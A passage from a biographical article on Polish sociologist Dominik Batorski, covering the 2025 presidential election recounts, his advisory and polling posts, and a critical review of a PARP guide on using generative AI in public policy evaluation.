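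### Recounts and the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court upheld the result on 1 July (Sąd Najwyższy, 2025). It had examined the ballots from 24 stations and found errors at 15. Officials had swapped the candidates' totals at 11 of these and miscounted votes at the other four. Correcting the errors gave Trzaskowski 1,741 more votes and Nawrocki 1,661 fewer, which reduced Nawrocki's lead to about 366,190. The head of the electoral commission thought tired officials had probably made the mistakes while entering data into the computer system.

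The court refused to order recounts on statistical grounds alone, saying this would be against the law. Two judges dissented. The government and European courts do not recognise the chamber that issued the ruling because of how its judges were appointed, though the same chamber had confirmed the 2023 election that brought the government to power.

Prosecutors had other legal means of inspecting ballots, and they had commissioned two expert opinions. According to Polskie Radio's *Poland's Prosecutor General to order recounting the votes in 296 commissions* (2025), Andrzej Torój of the Warsaw School of Economics calculated that Trzaskowski might have lost 18,500 votes under assumptions extremely favourable to him. The second expert, from the University of Warsaw, used a regression of second-round results on first-round results, much like the Batory Foundation model. Prosecutors recounted the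 votes at the stations that this regression rated most suspicious. Haman reported in *Statistical Detection of Errors/Fraud in Announced Election Results* that 83 of the 247 flagged stations had errors.

Notes from Poland's *Polish prosecutors reveal ballot errors in presidential election* (2025) gives slightly different totals, with errors at 84 of 250 stations. At 42 of them, officials had counted some of Trzaskowski's votes as Nawrocki's, and at 34 they had done the reverse. At 16 of these 76 stations, they had swapped all the votes. Nawrocki had received 1,538 votes too many and Trzaskowski 1,541 too few. Even if the court had examined none of these stations, the two sets of corrections together would reduce Nawrocki's lead by about 6,500 votes, less than 2 percent of it.

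The recount is good evidence for the team's general approach, although it checked Haman's list of stations, not the team's. About two thirds of the stations Haman flagged were false alarms, close to the 62 percent that the team's estimate implies for its own list. But the prosecutors checked almost no stations that the model had classified as normal, so the recount cannot show how many errors the model missed.

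Batorski and colleagues acknowledged that their method would miss small errors, such as the single misplaced vote that a recount in Zabrze had found. They also acknowledged that it could not detect organised fraud spread evenly across most stations. Moving about six votes per station from Trzaskowski to Nawrocki would have been enough to decide the election, and the model's constant would have absorbed the change.

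The team considered this extremely unlikely because more than 250,000 people took part in the count. Their check on who had nominated each station's chair supports this view, since the fraud would have had to work equally well at stations chaired by Trzaskowski's nominees. However, this argument is based on how elections are run, and the regression provides no evidence for it.

A random sample of stations would have been a better test. In Fundacja Batorego's *Stanowisko Członków Zespołu Ekspertów Wyborczych przy Fundacji im. Stefana Batorego* (2025), dated 30 June, seven members of the foundation's election expert team offered to design one. The team had done similar work after the 2014 local elections, and the signatories expected the new study to take at least several weeks. They cited the report and agreed that the data gave no reason to think the wrong man had won. But they thought the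 official totals were probably inaccurate and called the confirmed errors "glaring", whatever their scale. Flis signed the statement but Batorski did not. He did not necessarily disagree with it, because the report's author notes list only Flis as a member of the expert team.

The dispute continued after Nawrocki took office. By April 2026 prosecutors had charged 90 people with election-related offences, according to Myrcha (2026). CBOS, the polling institute whose council Batorski chairs, polled 1,000 adults in July 2025. It found that 35 percent thought irregularities might have affected Nawrocki's victory and 60 percent thought this unlikely. Feliksiak (2025), in *Opinia publiczna o ważności wyborów prezydenckich*, found that 68 percent of Trzaskowski's voters thought such an effect likely, compared with 5 percent of Nawrocki's.

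### Posts in polling and official statistics

Early in 2026 Batorski joined the Methods Advisory Board of the European Social Survey, which has measured attitudes in more than 30 countries over 12 rounds. The board advises on how to word questions, carry out measurements and compare countries. ICM's *Dominik Batorski Appointed to the Methods Advisory Board* presents the appointment as a chance for a Polish expert to influence these standards.

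His connection with Statistics Poland (GUS), the national statistical office, is less clear. The office's president appoints a Scientific Statistical Council to advise on survey methods. GUS's *Naukowa Rada Statystyczna* does not list Batorski among the council's members for 2020–2024, so any seat he held must date from a later term.

The prime minister appoints the seven members of the CBOS council from candidates put forward by academic bodies, according to AGH's *Dr Tomasz Masłyk from the Faculty of Humanities in the Council*. The council, whose current term runs from 2024 to 2026, approves the institute's research plan and annual report. The prime minister with the power to fill Batorski's post had raised the possibility of a full recount, but Batorski still concluded publicly that the errors had not changed the result.

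He has also worked on the institute's election estimates. In May 2025 he and three co-authors wrote its forecast for the first round, *Głosowanie w pierwszej turze wyborów prezydenckich (18 maja 2025)* (Sadowski, Roguska and colleagues, 2025), and he and five co-authors wrote its estimate for the second, *Głosowanie w drugiej turze wyborów prezydenckich* (Sadowski, Batorski and colleagues, 2025).

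Elections give pollsters a rare chance to compare their figures with a nearly complete count. In June 2025, Sadowski and Batorski assessed how representative CBOS's data were and how well they had predicted the presidential election (*Reprezentatywność i trafność prognostyczna danych sondażowych CBOS w kontekście wyborów prezydenckich*). A sample can have the right mix of ages and education levels but still get an election wrong if one candidate's supporters are less willing to answer. Batorski, Flis and Szulc noted in their report that same month that most polls had underestimated support for the far-right candidate Grzegorz Braun.

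The assessment was not independent. Batorski, who chaired the institute's council, and Sadowski, a council member, had both helped to produce the institute's estimates for the two rounds. The title page identifies both men as council members but does not mention that Batorski was the chair.

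## Advisory posts and public comment on AI

Batorski began advising Polish governments on digital policy more than a decade before he became chair of the CBOS council. According to ICM UW, he sat on the IT Council at the Ministry of Administration and Digitization from 2011 to 2013, under a Civic Platform government. In 2016 and 2017 he sat on the Council for Digitalization at the Ministry of Digital Affairs, under a Law and Justice government.

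He also worked on the National Broadband Plan, the government's plan for extending fast internet access, and on its updates. The website polishscience.pl mentions this work and a national strategy for developing social capital up to 2020, but does not specify which parts he wrote. His survey research was relevant to such plans because it had suggested that many people stayed offline for lack of skills or help, which a broadband connection does not provide.

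He seems to have come to AI through data analysis. He organised the Data Science Warsaw meetups for people working with data and machine learning, and has helped run or support larger events such as the Data Science Summit. In 2020 he and Kazimierz Schmidt, an official at the digital ministry, received the Marek Car Award for helping to create the conditions for an information society. The polishscience.pl award notice listed his subjects as machine learning and the social implications of AI.

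Since 2021 Batorski has been the Polish contact for IRCAI, an AI research centre under the auspices of UNESCO. In 2024 he joined the council of the Polish Economic Institute, a public research body. He was on the scientific council of NASK in 2023–2024 and, according to ICM UW, helps NASK develop analytical tools for public policy. NASK is also a customer of Sotrender, but it is unclear whether the firm worked for NASK while he was on the council.

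### A guide to generative AI in policy evaluation

In 2025 Batorski co-edited *Generatywna AI w badaniach* ("Generative AI in research"), a guide for officials and researchers who evaluate public policies (Olejniczak, Batorski and Pokorski, 2025). The Polish Agency for Enterprise Development (PARP) published it. Its 16 contributors tried AI on most stages of an evaluation: writing the specification for a commissioned study, analysing interviews and documents, reviewing literature, doing statistics, mapping networks and presenting results. Batorski wrote the introduction and conclusion with his co-editors, Karol Olejniczak, a professor of public policy, and Jacek Pokorski, who works at PARP.

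The introduction describes an experiment that PARP ran in late 2023 and early 2024. More than 200 people had helped prepare a paper on the challenges facing EU regional funding in Poland, first in conference workshops and then through the work of specialists. A PARP employee produced a paper of similar structure and length with a few simple requests to ChatGPT. The specialists' version was not yet online, so the model could not have copied it.

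PARP then sent one of the two papers, chosen at random, to each of 169 people who had attended the conference or sat on a steering committee for evaluation. None of them knew a second version existed. They rated the paper from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including completeness and how well it identified the main challenges. The AI-assisted paper averaged 4.3 to 4.4, depending on the chapter, and the specialists' paper 3.8 to 4.1. Batorski and his co-editors concluded that the experiment had confirmed its hypothesis that generative AI can match the work of a team of experts.

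That conclusion is too strong. Only 31 people replied, or about 15 for each paper if the replies were evenly split. If individual marks had a standard deviation of 0.7, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 between two groups of this size, like the gap for the specialists' best chapter, and a gap of half a point would be borderline. The people who replied may also have differed from the 138 who did not. The marks measure whether readers liked a paper, not whether it was correct, so a fluent summary of familiar problems could do well on all five criteria and still contain mistakes.

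The design's strengths were its random allocation and its inclusion of some respondents who had contributed to the workshops and so should have favoured the specialists' version. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, with fact-checkers as well as readers. The editors noted that a policy paper written with AI still needs public agreement, and that AI does not solve the old problem of getting decision-makers to use research.

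### Errors and checks

Other contributors described mistakes in more detail. Jacek Szut and Bartosz Ledzion, who wrote the chapter on instructing a model, gave one a file of official wage data for Polish municipalities. The model named a municipality as the best-paid that in fact ranked far from the top. That municipality had come first in several earlier surveys, and Szut and Ledzion attributed the error to the model's training data, which it had apparently used instead of the file.

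In *Przeglądy źródeł wspierane gen AI*, Olejniczak, Kupiec and Wojtowicz (2025) write that a literature review needs a broad set of good sources and an orderly procedure that others can see and repeat. In July 2024 they asked seven AI tools which typologies of policy instruments exist, to see whether the tools would cite a well-known 1998 book that divides policy instruments into carrots, sticks and sermons. The first three tools in the table are general models. The other four use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they search a collection of documents and then write an answer from what they find.

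| Tool | How it handled the 1998 book |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Cited it, but split its typology into two |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cited it, but split its typology into two |
| Meta AI | Placed the relevant chapter in a different book and gave only one of the three types |
| Elicit | Cited and described it correctly |
| Perplexity Pro | Included it among seven typologies |
| Scite | Described the typology, but cited a later summary |
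| SciSpace | Cited the relevant chapter, but relied mainly on later summaries |

One question is not enough to rank the tools, but it shows that their mistakes can be hard to spot. Only a reader who knew the book or checked it would notice that the two split typologies were wrong. The chapter also cites a 2024 experiment in which Gwon and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find studies for a medical review. ChatGPT suggested 1,287 sources, seven of which matched those that human reviewers had found.

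Language models did better with statistics. Kamil Filipek, a sociologist who directs an AI centre at Maria Curie-Skłodowska University in Lublin, wrote that they were very good at producing code for simple descriptive statistics and also capable at statistical modelling. He recommended checking the results and, where possible, the code. An analyst who runs the code on a local computer keeps control of the data and can see each step. An online service is quicker but makes the calculation harder to follow and may expose confidential information.

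The contributors' general advice was to break work into small tasks, choose a suitable tool for each and verify every result. In the conclusion, Batorski and his co-editors suggested asking whether any use of AI is safe, ethical and productive. These questions are easy to remember, but users still have the difficult task of answering them, and two officials could disagree about whether a use is ethical while both believing they had followed the advice.

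Newer models have long surpassed those in the guide, so its examples are a poor measure of how often AI makes mistakes now. Checking is still worthwhile, because an official who never checks cannot know whether a newer model is more accurate. PARP has continued its own trials, and *Pilotaż wdrożenia AI w PARP* (Jędrzejowski, Teichert and Fedoruk, 2026) reports on a pilot at the agency.

### Batorski's published views on AI

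The introduction and conclusion also contain opinions about AI in general. Batorski shares these opinions with Olejniczak and Pokorski, so it is impossible to tell which of the three first held each view or how strongly the others agreed. The opinions all date from spring 2025 and mostly concern people who do research for public bodies.

The three expected AI to take over part of the manual analysis of large datasets, leaving specialists to review its output and take on new tasks. They also expected work to move from outside contractors to evaluation units within public institutions. They reasoned that these units have few staff and that AI would let them do studies they previously had no time for.

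The best reply is that officials might save little time if they must verify every source in an AI-written review, and the PARP experiment did not measure working hours. Automating this work may also leave an institution short of people who can check the results later, because analysts learn to recognise bad ones partly by doing the work manually.

The editors were hopeful about public consultation. They argued that its main obstacle is time, because people have to study a subject before they can discuss it usefully. An AI assistant could summarise the evidence in plain language, answer questions during a meeting, find minority opinions among thousands of submissions, and perhaps even mediate between opposing groups. But the editors warned that relying too much on AI could reduce the role of the people affected and weaken their dialogue with researchers.

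They were also interested in using "synthetic stakeholders", AI-generated stand-ins for groups with an interest in a policy, to anticipate what evaluators should investigate. Lyubashenko (2026), who had contributed to the guide, was more sceptical in *Beyond stakeholder simulation*, arguing that AI is most promising for helping to process interviews and documents, not for replacing contact with stakeholders. This seems right, at least where the aim is to learn something new. A simulated farmer may summarise reasonably well what farmers have already said, but cannot report that a new subsidy form does not work. Batorski had raised a similar problem in 2006, when he asked whom the data from online samples represent.

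The two chapters focus on the risk that AI will produce too much text and that its precise style will create an "illusion of objectivity". They contain little on deliberate disinformation. A model trained on biased data may repeat or strengthen the bias, and officials could then use its judgements to decide which programmes to fund. One could reply that human evaluators are also biased, and that a model is easier to test, since a researcher can give it the same case a hundred times and change only the applicant's sex or home town. But this helps only if somebody runs the test before the institution relies on the model.

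Batorski and his co-editors discussed regulation in terms of professional standards rather than legislation. They considered it too early to set criteria for judging the use of AI in evaluation, because the technology was changing quickly and its uses were still unclear. They wrote that technologies are not deterministic and that people should find out what a tool can do in particular jobs before discussing the rules. The evaluation researcher Bianca Montrosse-Moorhead had already proposed criteria in 2023, including efficiency, fairness and credibility.

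Waiting risks letting institutions sign contracts and reorganise their work around a system before anyone agrees on how to judge it. Provisional criteria would be easier to revise than established habits. The editors' position is also less clear than it first appears, because the same conclusion calls for procedures and standards to keep AI-assisted analysis reliable, and their three questions are already criteria of a kind.

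They were cautious about how much language models understand. They wrote that such models had not reached general human intelligence but were beginning to match it in some fields. They explained that a model "does not think" but generates the text that best fits its context, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, without planning the text in advance.

This argument is weak, because a chess player also makes one move at a time and can still have a plan. The introduction itself later describes reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, criticise their own attempts and explore alternatives before they answer. The editors expected developers to combine these with ordinary language models in a single system that would choose when to reason at length. This was a safe prediction because OpenAI had already announced that GPT-5 would work this way.

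Neither chapter discusses alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) or catastrophic risk from AI. Batorski's advisory posts are not evidence of his views on either topic.

The introduction and conclusion both address Poland's dependence on foreign technology. The introduction presents two Polish language models, Bielik and PLLuM, as a response to the dominance of English-language systems, which often handle Polish grammar, law and history poorly. The conclusion warns that anyone who uses a large model in the cloud has to send documents to its provider.

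These are different problems, and the second could also be solved without a Polish model. A public office could run a foreign model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so no document would leave the building. Bielik's small size is another difficulty. It had 11 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had 671 billion. A smaller model may still be the better choice for routine letters in Polish, but an office would have to test that.

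### The Future Council

Tusk appointed the members of the Future Council on 10 February 2026, according to gov.pl's *Future Council* (2026). One of the council's first topics was to be technological sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to avoid depending on others for important technology. Tusk gave the council its legal basis on 31 March with an order published in Monitor Polski, *Zarządzenie nr 26 Prezesa Rady Ministrów w sprawie Rady Przyszłości* (2026).

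Under the order, the council's purpose is to find ways of turning Poland into a highly developed economy with a strong technological base. It has seven tasks:

- increasing the supply of good intellectual property from universities and research institutes
- shortening the path from research to a product on the market
- identifying barriers to testing and introducing innovations
- using public money to attract private capital and expertise
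- removing barriers to recruiting scientists, expanding infrastructure and safely releasing data
- improving links between start-ups, investors, universities and established companies
- changing public procurement so that the state creates demand for innovation

At the launch, the finance and economy minister, Andrzej Domański, named AI as a future source of Polish growth, but it is not on the list of tasks. The task closest to Batorski's work is releasing data for research and commercial use.

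Domański chairs the council, which must meet in person at least once a quarter. The members are unpaid. Centrum Informacyjne Rządu's official list, *Członkowie Rady Przyszłości*, has 19 names, including Domański's, although the English announcement could be read as meaning 19 members plus the minister. Eleven of the other 18 members are entrepreneurs or company executives, including the heads of the payments company Klarna, the AI voice company ElevenLabs and the satellite maker ICEYE. Sebastian Kondracki, one of the creators of Bielik, is also a member.

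Four members are academics: Batorski, the virologist Krzysztof Pyrć, the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski and Aleksandra Przegalińska, a vice-rector of Kozminski University. The other three are an astronaut, a vice-president of the state development fund and the head of a biotechnology association. Batorski is the only member listed as a sociologist. He could also count as a founder, but his entry omits Sotrender and mentions only his university work and data science.

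Having so many business people on the council helps because someone who has tried to sell a new product to a Polish ministry will know where the procurement rules get in the way. The same person may also profit from changing those rules, and the order does not require members to declare their interests. The issue is smaller for Batorski than for the head of a large defence company, but Sotrender sells research to public institutions and could benefit from access to more data.

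At the launch, Domański said the council would soon present its first recommendations, on speeding up decisions in important parts of the economy, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish PM appoints 'Future Council' to boost economic growth* (2026). Under the order, the council decides by agreeing on a common position, with at least half its members present. Its recommendations are therefore collective, and attributing one to Batorski would require a signed paper or a record of what he proposed. The chair can also assign work to individual members and set up working groups, so such documents could exist.
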